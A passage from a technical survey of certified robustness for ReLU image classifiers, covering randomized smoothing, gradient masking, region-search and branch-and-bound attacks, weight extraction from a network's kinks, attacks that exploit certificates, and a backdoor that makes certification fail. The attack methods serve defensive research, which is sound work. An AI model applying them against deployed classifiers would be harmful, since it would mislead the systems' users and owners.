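A ReLU network is exactly linear only until the noise crosses a kink, so the linear approximation can be wrong. At (−0.8, −0.8) in the running example, the approximation is x2 if the software takes ReLU's slope at zero to be 0. With σ = 0.5, the approximation gives class 0 a vote share of 0.945, but the real share is 0.893. The radius computed from 0.945 is 0.8, but the smoothed classifier's true radius is 0.744. This example tests only the linearisation step of the method, but it shows that the step can produce a radius that is too large.

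### Accuracy and cost in 2025 and 2026

The theorem covers any base classifier, but a network trained only on clean images usually gives scattered votes under noise, so its certified radii are small or zero. Cohen and colleagues trained on noisy images and reached 49 per cent certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. Salman and colleagues trained on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier and raised this to 56 per cent. Many later systems place a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, in front of an ordinary classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that on CIFAR-10, methods without a denoiser lose certified accuracy faster as the radius grows.

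Increasing σ raises the largest radius that can be certified, but it also obscures the image and lowers accuracy. Sun and colleagues therefore let a second network choose σ for each input. The certificate is valid only if that choice is constant throughout the ball, so they smooth the second network as well, certify its choice, and return the smaller of the two radii. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in per cent. All rows but the first come from their experiments, with N = 10,000.

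| Smoothed classifier | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, best σ for each radius | – | 49 | 37 | – | 19 |
| Denoiser, σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| Denoiser, σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Denoiser, σ chosen per input, fine-tuned | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Sun and colleagues emphasise their gains over an earlier method that also varied the noise. Compared with a classifier that uses a fixed σ of 0.5, theirs is slightly worse at every radius up to 1.5 and better only at 2.0, which is beyond the largest radius the fixed classifier can certify, 1.60. The advantage of their classifier is that one system covers both small and large radii. On CIFAR-10, their method took 22.6 seconds to certify each image, compared with 14.1 for standard smoothing on the same graphics processor.

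At a radius of 1, the smoothed model with σ = 0.5 has a certified accuracy of 52.4 per cent, more than twice the 22.4 per cent of the LipNeXt model trained for that radius. The networks differ in design and training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of smoothing. LipNeXt's certificates also have no sampling error and need only one pass through the network.

Several methods from 2026 try to reduce the number of passes. *RRISE* (2026) argues that the high number is built into standard smoothing, which estimates pA from scratch for every input, and proposes an estimator that shares information between inputs. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the certificate with a test that needs fewer passes, and set its threshold on a sample of unlabelled inputs. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, standard smoothing certified 70.1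 per cent of images, including wrongly classified ones, with 2,000 passes each. The new test approved 56.1 per cent with a single pass, plus 50 to determine the label. Running the full certificate on every image the test rejected raised the share to 72.4 per cent, at an average of 829 passes.

The saving comes with a weaker guarantee. Standard smoothing limits the chance of a wrong approval to α for every input. Zargarbashi and colleagues limit it only on average over inputs, to 5 per cent in this experiment, so it may be higher for a particular image or class. Their guarantee covers an attacker who alters inputs drawn at random from the same source as the sample, but not one who picks out the inputs on which the test fails.

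## How an attacker searches the linear regions

A certificate gives a lower bound on the true radius r*, and an attacker tightens the upper bound by finding smaller and smaller changes that alter the label. Most attacks follow gradients, but a ReLU network's gradient is exact only within the current linear region and can be useless beyond its boundary. An attacker who has the weights can compute where these boundaries are and search the regions directly. On one network, this search caused misclassification on nearly every image, while the best gradient attack failed on more than half.

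### One linear step at a time

A gradient attack computes the gradient g of the score and moves the input against it. Inside a linear region g is constant, so the attacker can also work out how far to go. The shortest step that brings the region's formula to zero is

δ = −f(x) · g / ‖g‖₂²,

and its length is |f(x)| / ‖g‖₂. DeepFool repeats this step, with a new gradient each time, until the label changes. PGD takes many small steps instead.

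In the running example, f(x) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), the input (0.8, 0.8) lies on the kink. Software that sets ReLU's slope at zero to 0 returns the gradient (0, 1) there. The first step lowers x2 by 0.8 and lands at (0.8, 0), where f is still 0.8 and the class is still 1. The step fails because the formula f = x2 holds only where x2 is at least as large as x1, and the step leaves that region at once. At (0.8, 0) the unit is on and the gradient is (1, 0). A second step of 0.8 leads to the origin, the nearest point in class 0, so the attack ends with a total change of size 1.131, which equals r*.

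The attack succeeded partly by luck. If it had accepted only steps that lower the score, it would have stopped at the start, because lowering x2 alone leaves f at 0.8. It also found the nearest boundary point only because the two edges meet at a right angle. If class 0 had a corner of 135 degrees and the input were equally far from the lines through both edges, the same two steps would end about 13 per cent farther from the input than the corner is.

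The local linear formula holds only inside its region, so Singla and Feizi certify the smaller of the input's distances to the boundary that the formula predicts and to the nearest side of the region. At (0.8, −0.5) the predicted boundary is 0.8 away and the kink is 0.919 away, so one linear step finds the true nearest boundary point. At (0.8, 0.3) the kink is only 0.354 away, so the certificate is 0.354, although r* is 0.854.

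### The generalized gradient at a kink

A function has no gradient at a kink, so optimisation theorists use a set of vectors called the generalized gradient. It contains the gradients of all the regions that meet at the point and every weighted average of them. At (0.8, 0.8), it consists of the vectors (α, 1 − α) with α between 0 and 1.

When the input moves from there in a direction u of length 1, f changes at the rate max(u1, u2). This is the largest value of g·u over all g in the set. The steepest descent is the direction that makes this largest value as low as possible:

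min over u of (max over g of g·u).

If u can be any vector of length at most 1, the minimax theorem lets us swap the minimum over u and the maximum over g. For a fixed g, the lowest possible value of g·u is −‖g‖₂, which is highest for the shortest g. The direction of steepest descent is therefore opposite to the shortest element of the set, and the rate of descent equals that element's length. Here the shortest element is (1/2, 1/2), with length 0.707, and moving in the opposite direction leads straight to the origin. The triangle relaxation gives the same vector at its best slope, α = 1/2, so the best attack and the best proof at this input use the same direction.

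The rule applies only to kinks that bend upwards, as a maximum does, but deep networks also have kinks that bend downwards, as min(x1, x2) does. For this minimum, the shortest element is again (1/2, 1/2) and again leads to the origin, 1.131 away, but lowering x1 alone brings the minimum to zero after a distance of only 0.8.

In *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, Croce and Hein (2018) found that the best adversarial example within a region typically lies where several kinks cross. The number of neighbouring regions there grows roughly exponentially with the number of crossing kinks, so computing all their gradients is impractical. They also remark that the borders between regions have zero volume and so play no role in practice, which is true of the images an attack starts from but not of the points where it ends.

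### Gradient masking

A classifier can have useless gradients at nearly every input without being any more robust. Suppose the running example first rounds each coordinate up to the next multiple of 1/255:

h(x) = ⌈255x⌉ / 255.

The rounded value is positive exactly when x is, so every input keeps its class and r* at (0.8, 0.8) is still 1.131. But h is constant between its jumps, so the gradient of f(h(x)) is zero almost everywhere and a gradient attack never moves from its starting point.

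This is an example of gradient masking, which *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) defines as any defence that works by making the gradient useless to attack algorithms. The gradient may be too small or too noisy, or it may point in the wrong direction, and the defender may have caused this without knowing it. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) points out that such defences exploit weaknesses in some attacks but do not remove the adversarial examples. Exposing these defences often requires a new attack designed for the specific network, which takes time and expertise.

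A failed attack gives no bound on r*, the distance from the input to the nearest adversarial example. It gives no lower bound because the attack may have missed an adversarial example, and no upper bound because it found no example whose distance could be measured.

### The CLEVER score

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a robustness score that does not depend on any attack. They called it CLEVER. It takes the form of a Lipschitz certificate with a local constant. For each rival class, let L be the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the two scores within a ball of radius R around the input. The score is then

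min(margin / L, R),

and the smallest value over all rivals counts.

L is too hard to bound tightly for large networks, so CLEVER estimates it. It draws random points in the ball, computes the length of the gradient at each, and keeps the largest value from each batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end, to these maxima. That upper end is the estimate of L, as the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains. Weng and colleagues proved that the underlying formula also holds for ReLU networks, using one-sided slopes where the gradient does not exist. They reported that CLEVER scores for large ImageNet classifiers agreed well with the sizes of successful attacks.

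In the running example, every sampled gradient has length 1, so the score is 0.8, a valid lower bound. With the staircase in front, every sampled gradient is zero, so the estimate of L is also zero. The score is then R, no matter how large the user sets R, even though the true radius is still 1.131.

CLEVER is meant only for Lipschitz functions, and a staircase is not one, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp. A ReLU network can compute such ramps exactly, so the masked classifier becomes an ordinary ReLU network with many kinks. If the ramps take up one part in 100 million of each step, the chance that any of the 204,800 random samples in the running example lands on a ramp is only about 0.2 per cent. Goodfellow added that numerical errors can have the same effect and that CLEVER gives no warning when they do. He also pointed out that CLEVER only estimates a bound, so its result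 is not guaranteed to be one.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the CLEVER score is a white-box tool for network designers, who know what their network does to its input. A designer can run the staircase as usual when computing the network's outputs but treat it as h(x) = x when computing the gradient. This works because rounding changes the input very little. The technique, called backward pass differentiable approximation, had already defeated several defences that mask gradients.

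They tested it on a 121-layer ImageNet classifier with two kinds of preprocessing that mask gradients. The table gives average L2 scores for 100 randomly chosen images, leaving out those the network misclassified. The last row gives the average size of the changes found by the Carlini-Wagner attack, a strong gradient method that searches for the smallest successful change.

| | Runner-up class | Random class | Least likely class |
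|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER, no preprocessing | 0.142 | 0.356 | 0.447 |
| CLEVER, colours reduced to 3 bits | 0.102 | 0.262 | 0.347 |
| CLEVER, JPEG compression | 0.115 | 0.278 | 0.363 |
| Carlini-Wagner attack | 0.206 | 0.528 | 0.661 |

Masking did not raise the scores, so the reply handles the staircase when the user knows it is there. Goodfellow had already allowed for that case, and his main point still holds because the sampling can miss a thin, steep region that nobody put there on purpose. A CLEVER score can therefore be above or below r*. The average scores in the table are below the attack's averages, as expected of lower bounds, but this does not prove that the score is a lower bound for any single image.

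### One small problem per region

Within one linear region, an attacker can find the best adversarial example exactly. For each rival class, Croce and Hein solve the problem

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to: x + δ is in the region, and the rival's score at x + δ is at least the original class's score.

Each hidden unit contributes one linear inequality, which keeps x + δ on the same side of that unit's kink. The result is a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves to the global minimum. The smallest solution over all regions and rivals is r*. (An attack on rounding errors, covered in "How a certificate can fail inside its own ball", also exploits the network's exact linearity within a region.)

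At (0.8, 0.3) in the running example, the program minimizes the distance to a point with x1 ≤ 0 and x1 ≥ x2. The nearest such point is the origin, so solving a single program gives r*. The point (0.8, 0.8) lies on the kink, which is an edge of both regions. Using the region on either side gives the same result, because the origin belongs to both.

The number of regions can grow exponentially with the depth of the network, so solving a separate program for each one is impractical. An attacker can instead give the whole search to a mixed-integer solver, which can rule out many regions at once. Tjeng and colleagues formulated the search this way, with an on/off variable for each undecided unit, as in exact verification. Given enough time, the solver returns the smallest adversarial change and proves that no smaller one exists. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework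 for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, call this the strongest attack possible for someone with massive computing resources, but note that it can take hours even on a small network.

Croce and Hein instead search a random selection of regions. Their algorithm starts from DeepFool's adversarial example and moves it back towards the input until it lies on the decision boundary. After solving the program for the input's own region, the algorithm alternates between sampling points around ten adversarial examples, each at most 1.5 times as far from the input as the best so far, and sampling only around the best. Each sampled point lies in a region, and the algorithm solves that region's program unless it already has. It checks at most 1,531 regions per run.

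Croce and Hein first compared the size of each attack's change with the exact minimum from a mixed-integer solver. They used 50 MNIST images and two small networks, one with a single layer of 50 units and the other with layers of 50 and 15. The figures are the percentages by which each attack's change exceeded the minimum. L-BFGS is the attack from the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues.

| Attack | One layer: average | One layer: worst | Two layers: average | Two layers: worst |
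|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region search | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 2.7 | 45.5 | 6.9 | 45.2 |
| L-BFGS | 27.5 | 129.4 | 1.8 | 34.6 |
| DeepFool | 12.3 | 60.6 | 14.3 | 59.5 |

The region search found the smallest adversarial perturbation for every image. The Carlini-Wagner attack came close to that minimum on average but was far off on some images. Carlini, Katz and colleagues found much the same in their exact comparison in 2017.

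The region search had a smaller advantage on larger networks. Croce and Hein trained 18 networks on MNIST, German traffic signs and CIFAR-10, with one, five or ten layers of 1,024 units. On 16 of them, the changes found by the Carlini-Wagner attack were on average 1.3 to 9.0 per cent larger than those found by the region search. On the other two, they were smaller by about 1 per cent or less, although on one of these two networks the Carlini-Wagner attack failed for 61 of 500 images.

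Region search can also get stuck. On one MNIST image, the Carlini-Wagner attack found a change barely a quarter the size of the one region search found. In a follow-up test, Croce and Hein took 79 images on which Carlini-Wagner had beaten region search by more than 5 per cent and ran their search seven times in a row, each time from the previous result. The repeated search found a smaller change than Carlini-Wagner on 24 of them.

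### Region search on larger networks

The first version ran on CPUs and handled only fully connected networks. Four months later, *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) extended it to convolutional and residual networks with up to 2.9 million units. A large network's inequalities do not fit in memory, so the new solver does not store them. Instead, it computes products of the constraint matrix with vectors through forward and backward passes of the network. It works on the dual problem and abandons a region as soon as the dual's lower bound on the distance exceeds the smallest distance found so far. The new solver made the attack more than 1,000 times faster.

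The new version also starts from training images of other classes, so it no longer depends on DeepFool. It uses binary search to find the boundary between each image and the input, then checks 400 or 500 regions from each start.

The table shows the percentage of 500 test images that the network still classified correctly under each attack, with perturbations limited to a given L2 size. Lower percentages mean a stronger attack. PGD ran with 10,000 random restarts, and the Carlini-Wagner attack ran for 100,000 iterations.

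| Data and training | L2 size | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Region search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 1.0 | 47.2 | 47.4 | 47.4 |
| MNIST, adversarial for L2 | 2.5 | 36.6 | 46.4 | 41.6 |
| MNIST, adversarial for L∞ | 2.0 | 53.6 | 64.4 | 3.2 |
| MNIST, certifiable for L∞ (MMR) | 2.0 | 27.0 | 41.2 | 4.8 |
| Traffic signs, adversarial for L∞ | 1.25 | 13.0 | 11.4 | 7.2 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial for L∞ | 1.25 | 32.4 | 12.0 | 13.0 |

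Judged by gradient attacks alone, the network in the third row would have seemed able to withstand L2 changes of size 2.0 on more than half of the images, but it withstood them on at most 3.2 per cent. The three attacks were equally good on the ordinary MNIST network, and PGD was the best on the one trained for L2 robustness. The region search is valuable mainly because it had no large failures. In the main experiments, on nine networks, it was never more than 5 percentage points behind the best attack, whereas each of the others was at least 50 points behind in at least one MNIST test.

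Croce and colleagues attacked the certifiable network with L2 perturbations well beyond the sizes for which good bounds were known, so their results do not contradict its certificates.

This reliability requires a lot of computation. On one graphics processor and 500 CIFAR-10 images, DeepFool took less than a minute, the Carlini-Wagner attack 55 hours and the region search 150 hours. PGD took 18 hours for each perturbation size tested, while the other attacks cover all sizes in one run. On the largest network, a residual network for CIFAR-10, region search and PGD were within 3 points of each other, but that test used only 100 images.

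### Branch and bound as an attack

Zhang and colleagues concentrated on images that nobody could classify as either robust or vulnerable. To find them, they ran two versions of PGD, each with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts, and then AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. They passed the surviving images to α,β-CROWN and called those it could not verify "hard instances". All these tests used the L∞ norm.

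Their attack, BaB-Attack, applies the verifier's branch and bound to the opposite task. A verifier has to rule out every part of the ball, so it usually splits the part with the worst bound first, and its search tree grows wide but stays shallow. An attacker needs only one adversarial example, which lies at the bottom of the tree, where every unit has a fixed state. BaB-Attack therefore goes deep quickly, combining three methods:

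1. In the beam search, the software splits several undecided units at once and computes a lower bound on the margin for each resulting part. It discards parts with a positive bound. From the rest it draws a limited number at random, favouring those with the lowest bounds, and splits them further.
2. Diving uses a pool of near misses, which are inputs that gradient attacks have brought close to the boundary without changing the label. If, say, 90 per cent of them have a certain unit on, the software fixes that unit as on. A mixed-integer solver then searches the much smaller problem that remains.
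3. The local search starts from one near miss and frees only the units on which the pool disagrees. The solver looks for a better setting of these units, and any improved near miss goes back into the pool.

The table compares BaB-Attack with a plain mixed-integer solver. Each had eight processor cores and an hour per image, and BaB-Attack also used a graphics processor. The times are averages over the runs that finished within that hour.

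| Network | Hard instances | Solved by mixed-integer attack | Time | Solved by BaB-Attack | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 47 | 20 | 66 s | 20 | 36 s |
| MNIST B | 616 | 20 | 2,210 s | 32 | 167 s |
| CIFAR-10 C | 151 | 3 | 989 s | 3 | 55 s |
| CIFAR-10 D | 265 | 1 | 867 s | 1 | 96 s |
| CIFAR-10 E | 914 | 3 | 1,852 s | 6 | 108 s |
| CIFAR-10 F | 1,207 | 9 | 938 s | 26 | 66 s |

BaB-Attack found adversarial examples for 88 of the 3,200 hard instances, compared with 56 for the plain solver. Local search contributed most. On MNIST B, beam search found 6 examples alone, 10 with diving, and 31 with local search instead of diving.

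The remaining 3,112 images are still undecided. On MNIST B, the verifier had proved 67.46 per cent of all test images robust, and earlier attacks had shown that at most 73.62 per cent could be. BaB-Attack lowered that limit only to 73.30 per cent. The earlier attacks had found 2,271 of the 2,303 images known to be vulnerable on this network, so a thorough set of gradient attacks can come much closer to the true figure than results on the L∞-trained MNIST network of Croce and colleagues suggest. That network was a harder test for gradient methods because the attackers measured changes in a different norm from the one used in training.

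Zhang and colleagues recommend their attack only for images on which attacks that need less computation have failed, and not for vision models too large for verifiers. Zhang reports in a set of slides on the work, *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*, that the verifier α,β-CROWN now includes the attack. α,β-CROWN won the 2026 verification competition and can use the attack to find counterexamples.

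### Recovering hidden weights from the kinks

All these region searches need the weights, but keeping the weights secret may not stop them, because an attacker who can query a ReLU network can locate its kinks and work out weights from them.

Suppose an attacker can query the running example but does not know its formula. They fix x2 at 0.3 and vary x1. The output is constant at 0.3 near x1 = 0 and equals x1 near x1 = 1. These two lines meet at x1 = 0.3, so the function has a kink at (0.3, 0.3). A few queries on either side of the kink give the gradients (0, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference, (1, −1), is the hidden unit's weight vector.

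In general, crossing the kink of a first-layer unit changes the gradient by a multiple of that unit's weights. The multiple depends on how strongly the unit affects the output, so the attacker learns the weights up to a scale factor. The position of the kink then gives the unit's bias on the same scale.

The sign is still unknown, because the change in slope is the same whether the unit switches on or off. In the running example, the sign doesn't matter, since x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) and x1 + ReLU(x2 − x1) are the same function. In a deep network, a wrong sign gives the next layer the wrong inputs, so the attacker has to determine the signs before moving to that layer.

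According to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026), Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used slope changes to recover fully connected networks of MNIST size, but their search for the signs took exponential time. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a polynomial-time method and extracted a network with 1.2 million parameters. Foerster and colleagues sped up the sign search further, which left recovering the weights up to scale as the slowest part.

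Deeper layers are harder because a unit that is off outputs zero, so the weights attached to it have no effect on the slope change. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes the usual solution, which is to collect many points on the same unit's kink. Different units in the earlier layers are on at different points, so each point reveals a different part of the weight vector, and the attacker scales the parts to match and combines them. The attacker therefore has to know which points belong to the same unit. In *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025), the attacker sorts points by how often the same weight vector recurs, because points from the layer under attack give the same vector repeatedly, while those from deeper layers give practically random ones. The TraintoDefend defence interferes with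 the sorting by changing how similar the units' weights are to one another, and the 2026 paper presents an attack that adapts its grouping to get around this.

These attacks have several limits:

- **Output access.** The methods described so far read the network's numerical scores. Extraction from labels alone is possible, as Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues showed in 2024, but *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) questions whether it really runs in polynomial time. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) carries out the whole attack on networks with four and six hidden layers, each only 16 units wide. The copies gave the same output as the originals on over 98 per cent of 100,000 random Gaussian inputs, which are not images. The attack recovered every unit except dead and almost-dead ones.
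- **Depth.** Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, gave their attack privileged access to the target's gradients, hidden activations and parameters. In the deepest hidden layer of their largest artificial network, it still recovered no ReLU units. With Leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope when a unit is off, it recovered 51 to 57. This fits the explanation that inactive units hide the weights.
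- **Precision and architecture.** *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that the polynomial-time attacks typically need 64-bit arithmetic and work only on relatively small or simple networks. They do not apply to the larger convolutional networks in that study, which compute with 16 bits. One recent attack on networks that are not fully connected also needs physical access, because it measures electromagnetic emissions to learn which units are on.

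By 2026, none of these attacks had recovered the weights of a large modern classifier through its kinks. But hiding the weights does not increase r*, and an attacker may not need them. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the Square attack, which tries random changes and uses only the network's outputs, found adversarial examples for seven of the hard instances. None of the other attacks that search the input space succeeded on more than two, although most of them had access to the weights.

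## How an attacker uses the certificate itself

An attacker who knows an input's certified radius can skip the ball of that radius, where no change alters the label, and start searching at its edge. Two published attacks exploit certificates without making any of them false. One uses certified balls to find smaller changes that alter the label, and the other makes large but hard-to-notice changes that produce a wrong label with a large certified radius. Other attackers only try to make inputs uncertifiable so that the system refuses to answer.

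### Stepping over the certified balls

*Et Tu Certifications*, by Cullen and colleagues, presents the Certification Aware Attack, which mainly targets smoothed classifiers. The attacker knows the noise level σ and can compute gradients of the vote shares by replacing each hard vote with a differentiable approximation. The attacker can also use the vote shares to compute a certified radius at every point it visits.

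Until the label changes, the attacker moves in the direction that shrinks the gap between the top two vote shares fastest. Every point visited has a certified ball in which the old label holds, so the next point should lie outside all of these balls. A binary search finds the distance ρ at which the path leaves them, and the attacker takes a step of length (1 + δ)ρ, where δ is a margin of 1 to 10 per cent. Fixed limits keep the step from becoming too short or too long.

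Once the label flips, every point in the certified ball around the adversarial example has the same wrong label, so the attacker can move straight back towards the original input without losing that label. The step is now (1 − δ)ρ, where ρ is how far the path stays inside certified balls of the new class. Each repetition makes the change to the input smaller.

Suppose the attacker knows the exact vote shares and uses a δ of 5 per cent and a minimum step of 0.02. Against the smoothed version of the running example, with σ = 0.5, the attacker needs only four steps. At (0.8, 0.8), the certified radius is 1.374 and the true radius is 1.517. By symmetry, the vote gap shrinks fastest along the diagonal.

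| Step | Length | Distance from (0.8, 0.8) | Class | Certified radius there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 1 | 1.374 |
| Out | 1.442 | 1.442 | 1 | 0.064 |
| Out | 0.067 | 1.510 | 1 | 0.006 |
| Out (minimum step) | 0.020 | 1.530 | 0 | 0.011 |
| Back | 0.011 | 1.519 | 0 | 0.001 |

The final change is only 0.002 larger than the true radius. It is 11 per cent larger than the certified radius, almost entirely because the certificate is loose.

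A real attacker has to estimate the vote shares by sampling. Cullen and colleagues also require the adversarial example to have a non-zero certificate, because an input with a radius of zero would probably attract inspection. With 1,000 noisy copies and an error probability of 0.005, the new class then needs about 54 per cent of the votes. In the running example, the nearest point that meets this requirement is 1.58 away, about 4 per cent beyond the true radius. The sizes this attack reports therefore overstate r* even when the search finds the nearest qualifying point. They can overstate it further when there are many classes, because the attack keeps whichever wrong class it reaches first, and another may be closer.

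### How much the certificates help

Cullen and colleagues tested the attack on smoothed 18-layer networks. For each attack, they chose the settings that gave the smallest changes while succeeding on more than 90 per cent of images. Where no setting reached 90 per cent, they chose the one with the highest success rate. The table compares the Certification Aware Attack with PGD, which also attacked the smoothed classifier but did not use the radii. All results are for σ = 0.5. The sizes of the changes and their excess over the certified radius are medians over successful attacks only.

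| Data | Attack | Success (per cent) | L2 size | Excess over certified radius (per cent) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Certification Aware | 90 | 2.02 | 82 | 0.34 s |
| MNIST | PGD | 91 | 2.17 | 96 | 2.04 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Certification Aware | 91 | 0.83 | 56 | 0.53 s |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 92 | 0.92 | 72 | 2.17 s |
| ImageNet | Certification Aware | 63 | 1.14 | 127 | 4.49 s |
| ImageNet | PGD | 82 | 2.05 | 211 | 51.46 s |

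On CIFAR-10 the two success rates are almost equal, so the comparison is fair. Using the certificates made the typical change about 10 per cent smaller and the search four times faster. The excess of 56 per cent also limits how loose the certificates can be, since the smoothed classifier's true radius is at most 1.56 times the certified one for at least half of the successfully attacked images.

The ImageNet result is harder to judge. The new attack's median is much smaller, but it failed on 37 per cent of the images while PGD failed on 18 per cent, and if an attack fails on the difficult images, its median excludes them. This selection does not explain the whole difference, because on images where every attack succeeded, the Certification Aware Attack found the smallest change 84 per cent of the time. But it was also better tuned, because Cullen and colleagues were able to tune PGD on only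 50 ImageNet images, compared with 500 for their own attack. At σ = 1, the Certification Aware Attack's success rate fell to 52 per cent, compared with 91 per cent for PGD.

The same trade-off appeared on a 110-layer CIFAR-10 network trained to enlarge its certificates. At σ = 0.5, the attack succeeded on 77 per cent of images with a median perturbation size of 1.09, while PGD succeeded on 95 per cent with a median of 1.73.

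The Carlini-Wagner attack did badly in these experiments. Its median change on CIFAR-10 was 3.13, more than three times that of PGD, although it had come close to the exact minimum change on small unsmoothed networks. This suggests the attack was poorly tuned or poorly suited to sampled vote shares, so PGD is the more informative baseline.

### A large certificate for a wrong label

The Certification Aware Attack ends close to the decision boundary, where the wrong label has a small certificate, so a user who distrusts small certificates could reject its results. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) introduces the Shadow Attack, which is designed to defeat that check as well. It searches for an altered image that looks natural, gets the wrong label and has a large certified radius.

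Such an image has to be far from the original. Suppose the original has certified radius R and the altered image has certified radius R′ for a different label. No input can have both labels, so the two certified balls cannot overlap, and the change δ must satisfy

‖δ‖₂ ≥ R + R′.

In the smoothed running example, (0.8, 0.8) and (−0.8, −0.8) have certified radii of 1.374 and 0.622, which add up to 1.996. The two points are 2.263 apart.

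The Shadow Attack therefore puts no limit on the L2 size. For a wrong class c, it minimises

(average loss for class c over noisy copies of x + δ) + λ₁C(δ) + λ₂TV(δ) + λ₃D(δ).

The loss is low when the base network assigns class c a high probability. Minimising its average over noisy copies pushes the vote towards c, and a nearly unanimous vote produces a large certificate. The other terms are penalties that keep the change hard to see, and the λs set their weights. C(δ) penalises large average changes in any colour channel. TV(δ), the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth changes. D(δ) penalises changes that differ between red, green and blue, so the attack mostly lightens or darkens parts of the image without shifting their colours.

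A smooth change to an image can have a very large L2 norm. For example, lowering every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.05 produces a change with an L2 norm of 0.05 × √3,072 ≈ 2.77 and a total variation of zero.

Ghiasi and colleagues used 400 noisy copies of each image and 300 optimisation steps. The attack found an adversarial example for every image on which the smoothed classifier gave an answer. A stricter version, which had to change all three colour channels equally, succeeded 98.5 per cent of the time. The table gives the average certified radii of clean images and of attacked images that the classifier labelled wrongly.

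| Data | σ | Clean images | Shadow Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the wrong labels have larger certificates than the right ones at every noise level, so a user who trusted only large radii would reject clean images before attacked ones. Ghiasi and colleagues claim the same for ImageNet, but their figures support this only at σ = 0.25, and barely. At the two higher noise levels, the spoofed radii are almost 40 per cent smaller than the clean ones, though still well above zero. This may be partly because they tried only ten of the 1,000 classes as targets, to save computation.

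The attack had similar results against CROWN-IBP, a method that trains networks so that interval and linear bounds can certify them against L∞ changes. At a radius of 8/255, nine small CIFAR-10 networks certified the correct label for an average of 27.9 per cent of clean images. After the attack, they certified a wrong label for 33.1 per cent. This second figure can count images that the networks already misclassified, so the attack may not have caused all of these errors.

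Each of these certificates correctly guarantees that the label is constant in a ball around the altered image, but the original image lies outside that ball. The evidence that the changes are imperceptible is weaker, because Ghiasi and colleagues support this claim with example images rather than a test of human observers.

### Making the system refuse

Many systems would use certificates at run time, answering only if the input's certified radius is at least some threshold r and otherwise passing the input to a fallback, such as a person. This makes it harder to get a wrong answer accepted, because an attacker must change an input with certified radius R by at least R + r. But it also makes it easier to cause a refusal. For Lipschitz certificates, and for smoothing with exact vote shares, the certified radius can fall by at most the size of the change, so the attacker needs a change of at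 least R − r to bring it down to r.

At (0.8, −0.5) in the unsmoothed running example, the exact Lipschitz constant certifies a radius of 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, an attacker must change the input by 1.3, to (−0.5, −0.5), to get a wrong answer accepted. But a change slightly larger than 0.3, well inside the certified ball, makes the system refuse to answer. Smoothing has the same weakness even without a threshold, because the software of Cohen and colleagues abstains on near-ties.

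In *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021), the attacker can influence training and uses this to plant a backdoor, a hidden reaction to a trigger that the attacker can later add to any input. The trigger makes certification fail, whereas the trigger of an ordinary backdoor causes a wrong label chosen by the attacker. In the experiments, the trigger was a white four-by-four-pixel square in a corner of the image.

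An attacker can use either of two methods to plant a trigger that can make certification fail. An attacker who can only contribute training data adds images that carry the trigger and have random labels, amounting to 1 per cent of the original data. The network cannot learn a stable answer for these images, so its margins on them are small. An attacker who supplies the finished network can also change the training objective, adding a term that rewards certification failure whenever the trigger is present. The table gives the percentage of test images that linear bounds certify at a given L∞ radius.

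| Data and attack | Victim's training | L∞ radius | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, poisoned data | ordinary | 0.02 | 86.6 | 15.6 |
| MNIST, poisoned data | certifiable | 0.02 | 97.2 | 33.8 |
| MNIST, poisoned data | certifiable | 0.05 | 94.8 | 93.6 |
| MNIST, attacker trains the network | – | 0.05 | 94.1 | 0.0 |
| Traffic signs, poisoned data | certifiable | 0.01 | 73.5 | 32.2 |

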